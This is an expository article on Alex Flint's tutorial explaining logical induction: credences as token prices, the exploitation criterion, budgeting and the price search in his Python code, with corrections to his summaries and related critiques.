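# Alex Flint's "Logical induction for software engineers"

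## The post and the theory it explains

"Logical induction for software engineers" is a long tutorial that Alex Flint published on 3 December 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites that host much of the discussion about AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. It explains logical induction, a mathematical theory of how a computer program can hold uncertain beliefs and revise them as evidence comes in. The theory comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set it out in *Logical Induction*, over more than 120 pages of definitions, theorems and proofs. Flint presents its core the way a programmer would document a library, with a specification, a type signature for each concept and a working implementation in Python.

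On the Alignment Forum, Flint describes himself as an independent AI alignment researcher. In a 2021 essay on why logical induction matters, he recalled picking up the paper the year before, when he was unsure how to contribute to AI safety. He was curious about the result but rather intimidated by it, and felt a little guilty about the time it took. On Sunday 18 April 2021 he gave a short talk on it in the Walled Garden, an online meeting place for LessWrong users. In the announcement, *Alex Flint on "A software engineer's perspective on logical induction"*, he said he had tried to make sense of logical induction and explain it afresh, as "a practical alternative to probability". An attempt to record the talk captured no sound, but Flint posted the slides and the code. He finished the full guide in December 2022, with support from the Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on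 risks to humanity's future, and from the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth. By then he no longer described logical induction as practical, but as "highly impractical" in its present form because it is so slow.

### A distant digit of pi

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the question of what the 10^100th digit of pi is. The natural answer is to give each digit from 0 to 9 about one chance in ten. The digit isn't random, because the definition of pi fixes it, but people lack the computing power to work it out. This is called logical uncertainty, and it differs from uncertainty about a coin that landed out of sight because enough thinking would reveal the digit but not how the coin fell.

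Ordinary probability theory does not allow the one-in-ten answer. Garrabrant and colleagues show why, using a nearer digit. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "the digit is a 7" is a truth of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the same argument applies to "the digit is not a 7", and the probability of a 7 must be zero. An answer of ten per cent breaks the laws in both cases. To follow them, a reasoner would have to recognise every logical consequence of what it already accepts immediately.

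A big enough computer would eventually get to the digit, but no computer could handle every case. Flint points out that the logical relations between sentences can be so complicated that applying the rules of probability amounts to deciding whether some computer program ever halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in general. There is therefore no general algorithm for updating beliefs by the laws of probability. A program that does run has to let the consequences of an observation spread gradually. If it is told that X and Y are highly correlated, and then told the value of X, its beliefs about Y may not change immediately.

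### Credences as prices

Flint describes a logical inductor as a program that takes in observations one at a time. Each observation is a logical sentence that the program has to treat as true. After each observation, the program outputs a belief state, which is a finite list of sentences, each with a number between 0 and 1 called a credence. Flint doesn't call these numbers probabilities because they need not obey the laws of probability.

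Everything has to be entered as true-or-false sentences. A continuous quantity x, for example, becomes a family of sentences of the form "x is less than a", one for each value of a. That family is infinite, but the program only has to handle the sentences that come up in observations, so it never needs an infinite list. In the 2016 paper, a "deductive process" supplies the observations. The standard example is a stream of theorems that, on day n, includes everything Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) can prove in at most n characters. Flint leaves the source of observations to the user, as probability theory does.

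Both the old theory and the new one use bets to define what makes a list of credences reasonable. They treat the credence in a sentence as the price of a token that pays $1 if the observations eventually confirm that sentence. A reasoner with credence 0.6 in a sentence will buy or sell its token for 60 cents.

Suppose the reasoner puts 0.8 on "the sky is blue" and 0.25 on "the sky is green", and the sky has to be exactly one of the two. A bookie sells the reasoner one token of each, for $1.05 in total. One token will pay $1 and the other nothing, so the reasoner loses five cents either way. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets guaranteed to lose money for the person who accepts it. (Flint gives these credences and says they ought to sum to 1. Strictly, that requires the extra assumption that the sky can't be both colours, which "the sky is blue or the sky is green" does not rule out.) The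 classical case for probability theory is that a reasoner is safe from every Dutch book if and only if it obeys the laws of probability.

But only a reasoner who has already drawn every logical conclusion is safe from every Dutch book. As Garrabrant and colleagues observe, the bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner hasn't worked out. A reasoner with credence 0.1 in "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7" will sell that token for ten cents. If the bookie has computed the digit and it is a 7, the reasoner loses 90 cents in every consistent world.

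Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow the reasoner to lose some money to better-informed opponents and rule out only losses that grow without limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no trading algorithm can make unbounded gains from the credences while its possible losses stay bounded. A trading algorithm here is a program that works out, at each update, how many tokens it would buy or sell at any given prices. It must do so in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of updates. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, which matters for computing the credences. Yuan describes the criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition.

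### The sky is blue

Flint's worked example follows one trading algorithm through three updates. The algorithm trades tokens for a single sentence, "the sky is blue", in quantities that Flint picked arbitrarily. At the first update it buys 6 tokens for $4.20, or 70 cents each. The tokens will be worth $6 if the sky is blue, a profit of $1.80, and nothing if it isn't. At the second update it buys another 3.5 tokens for $3.00. It has now spent $7.20 on 9.5 tokens, so it stands to gain $2.30 or lose $7.20. At the third update, the sentence arrives as an observation. This rules out the outcomes in which the sky is not blue, so the lowest and highest possible values of the algorithm's trades become equal.

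| Update | What happens | Tokens held | Total paid | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys 6 tokens for $4.20 | 6 | $4.20 | −$4.20 | +$1.80 |
| 2 | Buys 3.5 tokens for $3.00 | 9.5 | $7.20 | −$7.20 | +$2.30 |
| 3 | "The sky is blue" is an observation | 9.5 | $7.20 | +$2.30 | +$2.30 |

The post gives the first pair of values as a minimum of $4.20 and a maximum of −$1.80, but they should be −$4.20 and +$1.80. A smaller inconsistency is that the example lists $3.00 for 3.5 tokens, or about 86 cents each, while Flint's notes put the credence at that update at 0.8, which would make the cost $2.80. Neither error affects the point of the example, which is how to keep track of the two columns on the right.

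### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation depends on how the lowest and highest possible values behave as the trading algorithm trades through an endless run of updates, so winning $2.30 is not enough. Flint sketches three ways these values can behave.

- The highest value climbs without limit, but the lowest sinks without limit too. The algorithm might get rich or go broke, and this does not count.
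- Both values level off. The possible winnings have a ceiling, and this does not count either.
- The highest value climbs without limit and the lowest has a floor. This is exploitation, and a single trading algorithm that manages it is enough to show that the credences fail the criterion.

This matches the paper's Definition 3.5.1, under which a trading algorithm exploits the credences if the set of all plausible values of its holdings, across all updates, is "bounded below, but not bounded above". Flint's captions are less precise. For the first case he writes that the maximum and minimum both "keep growing unboundedly", which is right only if the minimum grows downwards. If both lines rise forever, the algorithm is clearly exploiting the credences, because it wins more and more in every possible outcome.

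It is also the kind that Garrabrant and colleagues start with. If credences stay at 0.5 on "1 + 1 = 2" forever and an algorithm buys one token at every update, its worst possible value falls to −$4.50 after nine updates, from nine tokens at 50 cents each. If the sentence is observed at the tenth update, the holdings are then worth a certain +$5.00, and they gain another 50 cents at every later update. The worst possible value never levels off here, although Flint's description of the third case suggests that it must. It only needs a floor, such as −$4.50. Flint states this correctly in his one-sentence definition, which requires that the value not become more and more negative without limit.

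Flint counts an outcome as possible if it is "logically consistent with what we have observed". Garrabrant and colleagues use a weaker test, under which an outcome stays plausible until the observations so far rule it out by Boolean algebra alone, the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A program can check this with a truth table. An outcome with the wrong value for the 10^100th digit of pi therefore stays plausible until the deductive process excludes it. Read literally, Flint's wording would bring the original problem back, since only one value for that digit is logically consistent with arithmetic, and nobody knows which.

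An algorithm can also exploit the credences without ever collecting any money. The definition concerns what the algorithm's holdings could be worth, although Flint informally says that no trading algorithm should "take more and more money from us". For example, the credence of a sentence that the observations never confirm or refute might halve at each update, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and so on. An algorithm that buys one token at each update never spends more than $1 in total, but after a thousand updates it holds a thousand tokens, which could be worth $1,000 as far as anyone can tell. The criterion therefore rules out letting the credence of an open question fall toward 0 in this way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the general result that if the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence, the limit of its credence is strictly between 0 and 1.

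The paper's example uses two sentences that are each unprovable, although the axioms prove that at least one of them is true. A trading algorithm buys ten tokens of one at 20 cents each and ten of the other at 30 cents each, spending $5 in all. Once the observations include "the first or the second", at least ten of the tokens are worth $1 each in every plausible outcome, so the holdings show a profit of at least $5. Flint says a token pays when its sentence appears in the observation stream, and under that rule these tokens would be worthless. But his method for working out the minimum and maximum uses what the observations still allow instead of that rule, so it gives the same answer as the paper.

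### A specification, not an algorithm

Flint explains this best by comparing it with sorting. We can specify that each number in a sorting program's output must be less than or equal to the next without specifying how to achieve this, and many different algorithms meet that specification. The logical induction criterion is also a specification. Any program whose credences meet it is a logical inductor, and what Garrabrant and colleagues prove from the criterion holds for all logical inductors. They also prove that at least one exists for any deductive process, by constructing it.

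The comparison does not extend to testing. You can tell whether a list is sorted by looking at it, but the criterion concerns an infinite sequence of belief states, so no finite part of that sequence can settle whether a program meets it. Flint reports one consequence from the paper, that a logical inductor would still be one if its credences for the first million updates were replaced with arbitrary numbers.

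The same holds for the digits of pi. Suppose a logical inductor must assign credences to a series of claims that ever more distant digits are 7s, each long before anyone could compute the digit. If the credences kept returning to 0.15, a trading algorithm could sell a token for 15 cents each time and pay out $1 on about one in ten, gaining five cents per token on average. Garrabrant and colleagues use this idea to prove that the credences must eventually settle at about 10%, assuming that no efficient method can predict such digits. The theorem puts no limit on how long that takes, so a logical inductor could assign 0.9 today to the claim that the 10^100th digit is a 7 and still meet the criterion.

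## How the algorithm sets its credences

Flint's code is a small Python package built around one function, `update`. Each call takes an observation and a trading algorithm and returns a belief state. According to the package's documentation, the Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python*, `update` implements algorithm 5.4.1 from the 2016 paper and is written for simplicity rather than efficiency.

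The program works out what the trading algorithms would buy and sell at various prices, then sets its credences to prices at which they can gain almost nothing. Flint and the paper use different names for most of the parts.

| Flint's name | The paper's name | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithm | Trader | Produces one trading policy per update |
| Trading policy | Trading strategy | Pairs sentences with trading formulas |
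| Trading formula | Expressible feature | Gives the number of tokens to buy or sell at any given prices |
| `compute_budget_factor` | Budgeter | Limits how much a trading algorithm can lose |
| `combine_trading_algorithms` | TradingFirm | Adds many budgeted policies together into one ensemble |
| `find_credences` | MarketMaker | Searches for credences at which the ensemble can gain almost nothing |
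| `LogicalInductor.update` | LIA | Runs the whole procedure once |

The match is close but not exact. For example, `compute_budget_factor` returns only a scaling factor, while Budgeter returns the trade after scaling.

### Orders that depend on the price

A trading algorithm submits each order as a formula because the size of the order depends on the price. The formula can also use past prices and the prices of other sentences. Flint lists six building blocks for these formulas: a constant, the credence of a sentence, the sum of two formulas, their product, their maximum, and the reciprocal of a formula.

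The reciprocal needs a restriction that Flint leaves out. If p is the price in dollars, the formula 1/(p − 0.5) buys a thousand tokens when the price is a tenth of a cent above 50 cents, sells a thousand when it is a tenth of a cent below, and is undefined at exactly 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues allow only a "safe" reciprocal, 1/max(1, x), which is continuous. They can still build ordinary division from it whenever the divisor stays above some fixed positive number. According to the Monastic Academy, the package's formulas follow the same appendix of the paper, so the omission is probably only in the post's wording.

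Jumps are a problem because the prices depend on the orders and the orders depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. The sentence's token pays $1 if the price is below 50 cents, which makes it worth buying, and nothing otherwise, which makes it worth selling. A trading algorithm that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore profit at every possible price.

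A continuous formula can't jump from buying to selling. The order has to pass through zero, so at some price the algorithm does nothing. In effect, it can distinguish prices only to a finite precision. Flint adds that if trading algorithms could submit finished trades instead of formulas, the reasoner would need a program that beats every possible program.

### Finding the price

The notebook that comes with the post has a trading formula for the sentence "socrates is a man":

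quantity = min(1, max(−1, 8 − 10p))

This buys one token if the price is 70 cents or less. The order shrinks to half a token at 75 cents and to nothing at 80 cents. Above 80 cents the order is negative, meaning a sale of half a token at 85 cents and one token at 90 cents or more.

In the text, Flint describes a different formula, which buys below 0.8 and orders nothing above it. But the syntax tree printed in the same notebook has a minimum of −1, not 0, so the formula does sell. This affects the answer because a formula that never sold would have nothing to gain at any price from 0.8 to 1, and the search could stop at any of them.

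Because the trader also sells, 0.8 is the only credence at which its maximum possible gain is zero. At 75 cents, it buys half a token and gains 12.5 cents if the sentence is true. At 85 cents, it sells half a token and gains 42.5 cents if the sentence is false.

It is easy to see that such a price must exist for one sentence. For many sentences, whose formulas can all refer to each other's prices, Garrabrant and colleagues need Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. They define an adjustment that adds to each sentence's price the number of tokens the policy orders at the current prices, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. They admit that adding tokens to prices is odd, but the adjustment is continuous and always produces another list of prices between 0 and 1, so the theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list unchanged.

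In that list, any sentence the policy buys must already have a price of $1, since otherwise the adjustment would raise it, and any sentence it sells must similarly have a price of $0. The policy can't gain in any outcome, because a token bought for $1 pays at most $1 and a token sold for $0 brings in nothing.

The theorem doesn't give a method for finding these prices, and repeating the adjustment may not lead to them. In the notebook's example, a price of 0.75 moves to 1 and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The algorithm therefore uses brute force, going through the belief states with rational credences, computing the policy's largest possible gain for each, and stopping at the first one where this gain is within a set tolerance. The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, but the formulas are continuous, so there are rational credences close enough to meet the tolerance.

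A proof in the paper shows only that this search always finishes, though Flint writes that it shows the search can find a good approximation "efficiently". A few paragraphs later, he calls the algorithm "vastly inefficient".

The notebook sets the tolerance at 0.01, or one cent, so prices from about 0.795 to 0.801 pass. The range extends further below 0.8 than above it because a trader can gain only 20 cents by buying a token at about 80 cents, but can gain 80 by selling one at that price. The search returned 4/5, the simplest fraction in the range and the exact solution.

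In the full algorithm, the tolerance halves at every update. Flint's explanation starts at $1, which keeps the total under $2, but he then describes the code as starting at 1/2, which keeps it under $1. The paper also starts at 1/2. The total limits what the policies can gain over the endless run, and it only has to be finite, so either starting value works.

### Budgets

This is enough to defeat one trading algorithm. To defeat several at once, the program combines their policies into an ensemble and sets prices against the ensemble. Adding the policies together would not work, because if one algorithm gained a dollar at every update and another lost a dollar, their sum would never gain anything, and the program could fail to detect that the first was exploiting it.

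The solution is to give each algorithm a budget and shrink any trade that could exceed it. Garrabrant and colleagues multiply each trade by the smallest value of the following expression over all the outcomes that are still plausible:

1 / max(1, L / (b + V))

Here b is the budget, V is the value of the algorithm's earlier trades in that outcome, and L is what the new trade would lose in it. Suppose an algorithm has a budget of $2 and its first trade could lose up to $5. Then V is 0, L / (b + V) is 2.5, and the factor is 1/2.5, or 0.4. The program reduces the trade to 40% of its size, so the trade can lose at most $2.

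After that, this copy of the algorithm never trades again, even if the bet later turns out well, because the paper's rule sets all later trades to zero once the unscaled trades could have lost the whole budget. A copy with a budget of $6 would make the first trade in full and have $1 left in the bad outcome. If its next trade could lose another $3 in that outcome, the program would cut that trade to a third of its size.

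The possible loss L depends on the current prices, which the program hasn't set yet. The scaling factor must therefore be a trading formula too, which requires the safe reciprocal. The budgeted policy is still continuous, so the fixed-point argument still applies.

Budgeting is also the step where observations affect the credences. Flint notes that no other part of the algorithm uses the rules of propositional logic. The price search checks every combination of true and false for the sentences, including those the observations have ruled out, so observing a sentence doesn't directly raise its credence.

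The program raises its credence in an observed sentence indirectly, by bankrupting the trading algorithms that bet against that sentence. Suppose "the sky is blue" arrives as an observation while its price is still 40 cents. An algorithm that sells the token at that price loses 60 cents in every plausible outcome, so algorithms that keep selling run out of money and drop out. The buyers stay in, and eventually the program can limit their gains only by setting the price close to $1.

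### Combining all the trading algorithms

No one knows in advance how much a successful algorithm will have to risk, so the ensemble includes a copy of each algorithm for every whole-dollar budget. Garrabrant and colleagues give the copy of algorithm number k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The first algorithm's $1 copy has a weight of 1/4, its $2 copy has 1/8, and so on. Each extra dollar of budget halves the weight, so the whole ensemble can never lose more than $2.

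There are infinitely many budgets, but at any update the program can compute one so large that no algorithm could have exceeded it. All copies with larger budgets make identical trades, so the program can add them up as a single term.

The criterion covers every polynomial-time trading algorithm, and there are infinitely many of those too, so the program adds one to the ensemble at each update. Flint says it does this by listing all Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of computer programs. But some Turing machines never halt, and a plain list would eventually include one that prevented the update from finishing. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by pairing each machine with a polynomial that sets a time limit. If the machine hasn't produced a valid policy within the limit, it makes no trade at that update. Every polynomial-time trading algorithm appears somewhere in the list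 of pairs.

Suppose that one of these algorithms exploits the credences. Its possible losses are bounded, so a copy with a large enough budget makes the same trades once it joins the ensemble. The trades it missed before joining can change its total by only a fixed amount, so the copy also gains without limit. The copy has a fixed positive weight, and the rest of the ensemble can lose at most $2, so the ensemble gains without limit too. But the price search keeps the ensemble's total gains under $1, so no algorithm in the list can exploit the credences.

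The same argument limits how much a single algorithm can win. The ensemble gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so one copy's weighted gains must be under $3, and its actual gains under 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. This limit is $12 for the first algorithm's $1 copy and about $3.2 billion for the twentieth algorithm's $10 copy.

A trading algorithm can keep making money long after it joins the ensemble, as long as its total gains stay below a limit. So Flint isn't quite right that any trading algorithm can exploit the credences for only finitely many steps.

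The ensemble also determines which sentences get a credence. The program includes every sentence that some policy trades and every sentence whose price some formula looks up, because other credences wouldn't affect any trades. The order in which algorithms join the ensemble therefore determines when a sentence first gets a credence.

### How long it takes

Flint identifies three things that grow exponentially with the number of sentences: the belief states to try, the outcomes to check for each belief state, and the copies of the original formula inside each budgeted formula. With ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are over 10^20 belief states, and the program would have to check each against 1,024 outcomes. The search also slows with every update because the tolerance keeps shrinking.

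Flint concludes that the algorithm is "at least thrice-exponential" in the number of sentences, not counting the time to go through the list of trading algorithms. In computer science, "triply exponential" usually means a tower of exponents such as 2^(2^(2^m)). The growth Flint describes comes from nested loops, whose step counts multiply. Three nested loops of 2^m steps each take 2^(3m) steps in total, which is hopeless in practice but far smaller than 2^(2^(2^m)).

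Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time. They call it "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the program lists trading algorithms and rational numbers. They wrote their definitions to make the theory clear rather than the algorithm fast.

One proven limit applies to every logical inductor, however it is programmed. The credence of a provable sentence eventually approaches 1, but no program can calculate a deadline by which it will be within a given distance of 1 and stay there. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any sentence is provable, and no general method can do that. You would search for a proof while also looking for a time after the deadline when the credence was still too low. One search would have to succeed, because the credence of an unprovable sentence settles below 1.

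### A test run

The user of the Python package supplies the next trading algorithm with each call to `update`. The package doesn't list all Turing machines, because Flint found that doing so would make testing "completely impractical". In his own tests he put the most interesting algorithms first. A run like this shows how the procedure works, but it doesn't meet the logical induction criterion, because the credences are protected only against the algorithms the user has supplied.

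The notebook's run has three updates.

| Update | Observation | Credence in "socrates is a man" | Credence in "socrates is a man → socrates is mortal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "socrates is a man → socrates is mortal" | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | "socrates is mortal" | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "socrates is a man" | 0 | 1 |

After the first update, the program gives credence 0 to the sentence it has just observed. Its credences of 0 for "socrates is a man" and the "if–then" sentence are also inconsistent, since the "if–then" sentence is automatically true if Socrates is not a man. Anyone could take both tokens for free and be certain that at least one would pay $1, which is a Dutch book. After the third update, "socrates is a man" still has a credence of 0, although the program has just observed it. "Socrates is mortal" never gets a credence.

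The example in the Monastic Academy's documentation is just as odd. After one update, "the sky is blue" has credence 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has credence 0, even though the first implies the second. After the next update, the two credences are swapped.

Results like these can occur without a bug, because the tolerance at the first update can be too loose to rule out any credence. For example, a trading algorithm that deals in one sentence and never orders more than one token can gain at most $1. Under the paper's weights, its copies add up to half of the original, so the ensemble can gain at most 50 cents. This equals the tolerance for the first update, so any credence from 0 to 1 passes.

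The credence of 0 at the third update probably has a different cause. Flint set up all three trading algorithms in this run to trade on the "if–then" sentence. A sentence's credence rises only when an algorithm keeps buying it, and none of the three seems to have been buying "socrates is a man".

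## Why Flint thinks the result matters

In the 2022 post, Flint thinks logical induction matters because a program can always compute the credences, "even when reasoning about contradictory, uncomputable, or self-referential questions". Logical induction is best known as a theory of uncertainty about logical facts, such as distant digits of pi. Flint agrees that it covers these, but he sees this uncertainty as a by-product, since a program that works through consequences gradually needs some way to handle the ones it hasn't reached yet.

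Garrabrant and colleagues introduce their work by saying that they "focus entirely" on logical uncertainty, but other parts of their paper support Flint's reading. They designed their algorithm only to be computable and hard to exploit, which are two of the seventeen properties they list that people have wanted from a reasoner with limited time to think. Ten of the others followed from those two. They also say that the framework isn't specific to logic. If the basic true-or-false claims were the bits of a webcam image, the program would learn to predict the webcam feed.

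Still, computability alone does not guarantee sensible credences about logical facts. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a much simpler program that gives every sentence a credence of 0 and changes it to 1 when it finds a proof. That program is computable and eventually gets every provable sentence right, but its credence of 0 in an open question is no guide to the answer. Flint is more careful at one point in his 2021 essay, where he calls explicit uncertainty "one reasonable way" to deal with half-processed logical information.

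### Two lenses

That essay, "Probability theory and logical induction as lenses", gives Flint's fuller argument. It starts with his earlier view, formed after reading the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that there was hardly any difference between probability theory and having beliefs. Jaynes had three requirements for reasoning under uncertainty: degrees of plausibility are real numbers, they agree with common sense, and different ways of reasoning to the same conclusion give the same answer. He showed that only the sum and product rules of probability theory meet all three.

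Flint now thinks this was a mistake, because nobody can build a machine that follows probability theory in every case. Machines that hold uncertain beliefs are a real phenomenon, and probability theory is one "lens" for studying them. Someone who uses the same lens for years can forget it is there. Flint therefore recommends looking through a second one, even if the first is more powerful, because doing so shows which features belong to the machines and which to the theory.

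Flint's second lens is logical induction. Its guarantees are weaker than those of probability theory, but a machine can meet the logical induction criterion however complicated the relations between the machine's beliefs are. Probability theory also constrains each belief state separately, while the logical induction criterion applies to the whole sequence of belief states.

Flint notes that a reasoner who follows the rules of probability theory gets certain benefits, and that a reasoner can't get those benefits without following the rules. For logical induction, he argues only that logical inductors get certain benefits, not that a reasoner has to be a logical inductor to get them. Jaynes's argument singles out one set of rules, but many different programs are logical inductors, and two of them can disagree about a question for any length of time.

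In the last part of the essay, Flint argues that engineers who build safety-critical AI systems need theories that tell them which properties a system will have if they follow a particular design. The engineers can then decide whether they want those properties and whether they can work within the design the theory requires. Few such theories exist for intelligent systems, and Flint values logical induction most for showing what one can look like.

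The 2022 post leaves out the safety argument. Flint ends the post by calling the theory "a stunning achievement of the 2010-era AI alignment community", because it takes a very different approach to a basic part of intelligence. He also hopes the theory will lead to something more practical than probability theory, even for people with no special interest in logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues, however, call the algorithm itself "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

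### What a logical inductor guarantees

The benefits Flint cites are theorems from section 4 of the 2016 paper. He summarizes them in nine one-line descriptions and warns that the exact definitions are "extremely subtle". Some of the descriptions are accurate, but three could mislead readers.

The first group of theorems concerns convergence and coherence. The credence of each sentence settles toward a limit. If it kept swinging between below 0.4 and above 0.6, a trading algorithm could repeatedly buy one token at the low price and sell it at the high price. The algorithm would gain at least 20 cents each time and never have more than 40 cents at risk.

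The limits also obey the laws of probability. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and their credences stay at 0.4 each while the credence of "A or B" stays at 0.7. A trading algorithm could sell one token of A and one of B for 80 cents in total, and buy one token of "A or B" for 70 cents. The payouts cancel in every plausible outcome, so the algorithm would gain ten cents at every update.

Flint writes that the credences "eventually become consistent" with the sum and product rules, which suggests that they are consistent from some point on. The theorem covers only their limits. Flint correctly says in the essay that, at any particular time, someone can generally still make a Dutch book against a logical inductor.

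Demski's 2012 algorithm was already computable and, according to Garrabrant and colleagues, coherent in the limit. They say the main appeal of logical induction is that its credences become reasonable in good time, often long before a proof is available.

Their example is a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The only way to check a particular input is to run the program. Suppose this takes one day for the first input, ten for the second and 100 for the third, so that the tenth takes a billion days. The claim "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is still easy to write down for every n, and a logical inductor learns the pattern. From some point on, its credence in the nth claim is close to 1 by update n. If these credences kept falling well below 1, a trading algorithm could repeatedly buy a token for well under a dollar, wait for the program to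 finish and collect a dollar. The credences for the three separate outputs also come to add up to about 1, even if nobody can predict which output is right.

Flint's version of this theorem requires "an efficient deduction algorithm" that eventually proves the sentences. But only the list of sentences has to be easy to produce. The proofs can be any length, so his wording leaves out the most impressive part of the result.

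Flint's claim about calibration is the least accurate. He says that if the credences for all the sentences in some set converge to p, roughly p% of those sentences will turn out to be true. But credences converge to 100% for provable sentences and to 0% for refutable ones. A credence can converge to 80%, for example, only if the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence, in which case it never turns out to be true or false.

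The actual theorem is about credences while they are still being updated. It covers a list of sentences that the axioms either prove or disprove, and uses the credence in the nth sentence at update n. Among the sentences with a credence of about 0.8, the share that are true converges to about 80%, if it converges at all.

The share of true sentences may not settle. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where a very distant digit of pi determines whether all the sentences in a group are true or all are false. If nobody can predict the digit, 0.5 is the right credence for each sentence, but after a billion true sentences in a row, the credences look badly calibrated. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the share of true sentences keeps returning to about the right value. A separate theorem on bias, which Flint summarizes fairly, shows that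 if the frequencies settle down, no efficient method can find a predictable error in the credences.

He is also right about non-dogmatism, the result that the credence of an open question never converges to 0 or 1, although it can be 0 at a particular update. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result for theories with infinitely many axioms, such as standard set theory. In the limit, a logical inductor gives a positive probability to all the axioms being true together, provided that they are consistent with the theory it starts from. If each axiom were an independent coin flip, that probability would be zero.

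### No deadlines

All of these results concern the long run. A logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if its credences for the first million updates, or any other fixed number of updates, are replaced with arbitrary values. The criterion alone therefore guarantees nothing about a machine that will be switched off after that many updates. This is a serious problem for the safety argument, because engineers need to know how a system will behave while people are using it.

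Flint concedes in the essay that the theory guarantees nothing about credences at any finite time and isn't a complete account of how to build systems that do what people want, only "a step in that direction". A particular algorithm can guarantee more than the criterion does. The 2016 paper's algorithm limits from the start how much each trading algorithm can win, but the limits are loose and it is far too slow to use.

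### The limiting credences fail the test

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, proves that a reasoner whose credences never change is not a logical inductor. This is true even if the reasoner starts with the credences that a logical inductor converges to, though it seems natural to think of those as perfect.

The proof uses an endless string of bits that the observations give no information about. There are 1,024 possibilities for the first ten bits, and their credences must add up to 1, so at least one of them has a credence of 1/1,024 or less. A trading algorithm works through all the possible beginnings, starting with the shortest. At each update it sells what it holds and spends $1 on the next one. The prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and never has more than $1 at risk. When it reaches that ten-bit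 beginning, its dollar buys at least 1,024 tokens, which could be worth $1,024. Longer beginnings are even cheaper, so the possible value of its tokens has no limit. A real logical inductor can prevent this by changing its prices, for example by raising the price of whatever the algorithm is about to buy.

Diffractor took this as a sign that the criterion is too strong and suggested two ways to relax it. One was to ignore gains that occur only in a set of outcomes with zero probability. The other was to require that the value of the holdings climb to infinity, since in the proof it is usually at −$1 and occasionally jumps. A commenter sketched an argument that fixed credences would fail the second version too.

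The worry came up again in the comments on Mark Xu's non-technical guide to logical induction. One reader called the result "pretty troubling". Another found it puzzling but "far from damning", because logical inductors still come to trust their later credences more than their present ones. The second reader also described work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that does allow fixed credences. As this reader remembered it, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every possible stream of observations also meets the original one, so relaxing the criterion would gain very little. That would largely answer the worry, but the reader later said that nobody had written up the theorem yet.

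The result weakens the idea of a perfect final state more than it weakens Flint's case. He is interested in machines, and no machine could use the limiting credences about arithmetic, because no program can compute them. Flint mentions the result in his post and concludes that logical induction is about how credences behave over time, not where they start or end.

### Is computability the difference?

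Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of ideal prediction. Solomonoff's predictor assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about a stream of data, with simpler ones getting more, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem. It is uncomputable, which looks like the obvious difference between the two theories.

Another commenter on Xu's guide disagreed, arguing that Solomonoff's method becomes computable if you limit the complexity of the hypotheses, and that logical induction becomes uncomputable if you remove the limits on the trading algorithms. The commenter concluded that the important difference must be something other than computability.

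Garrabrant and colleagues offer a better candidate. Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to predict the data, but a trading algorithm only has to find a mistake in the current credences. If the tokens for a sentence and its double negation have different prices, an algorithm can buy the cheaper one and sell the other without knowing what the sentence means. Many small corrections like this add up to credences that respect logic.

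Flint's emphasis still has some merit. He points out that statisticians usually have one theory of what they should compute and another of how to approximate it, with few strong guarantees about how the two will compare over time. Solomonoff prediction is an example. Its predictions depend on which universal Turing machine (roughly, which programming language) we use to measure simplicity. Its defenders reply that different choices lead to the same predictions given enough data, and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies conflict, because the approximations do not always converge. By contrast, logical induction's guarantees apply directly to a program that someone could write.

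But nobody could run that program long enough for it to be useful. A practical system would have to approximate it, and the guarantees would not automatically carry over. So the gap Flint describes would reappear between a logical inductor and a program fast enough to use.

### Contradictory observations

Flint says logical induction can handle "contradictory" questions, but this depends on where the contradiction is. It can reason about theories that contradict themselves. Given an efficiently produced list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns by update n to assign a low probability to the nth theory being consistent, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is extremely long.

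The logical induction criterion becomes empty when observations contradict each other. Garrabrant and colleagues assume throughout section 4 that the axioms are consistent, though their proof that a logical inductor exists doesn't require this. Suppose a program observes "the sky is blue" and later "the sky is not blue". No outcome fits both, so from then on a trading algorithm's holdings have no plausible values. Only the values from before the contradiction count. They cover a finite number of updates, so they can't grow without limit, and no trading algorithm can exploit the credences. Even a program that gave every sentence a credence of 0.5 forever would qualify as a logical inductor. The paper's own algorithm would need an extra rule to keep running, because its budget step takes the smallest value over all plausible outcomes, and there would be none.

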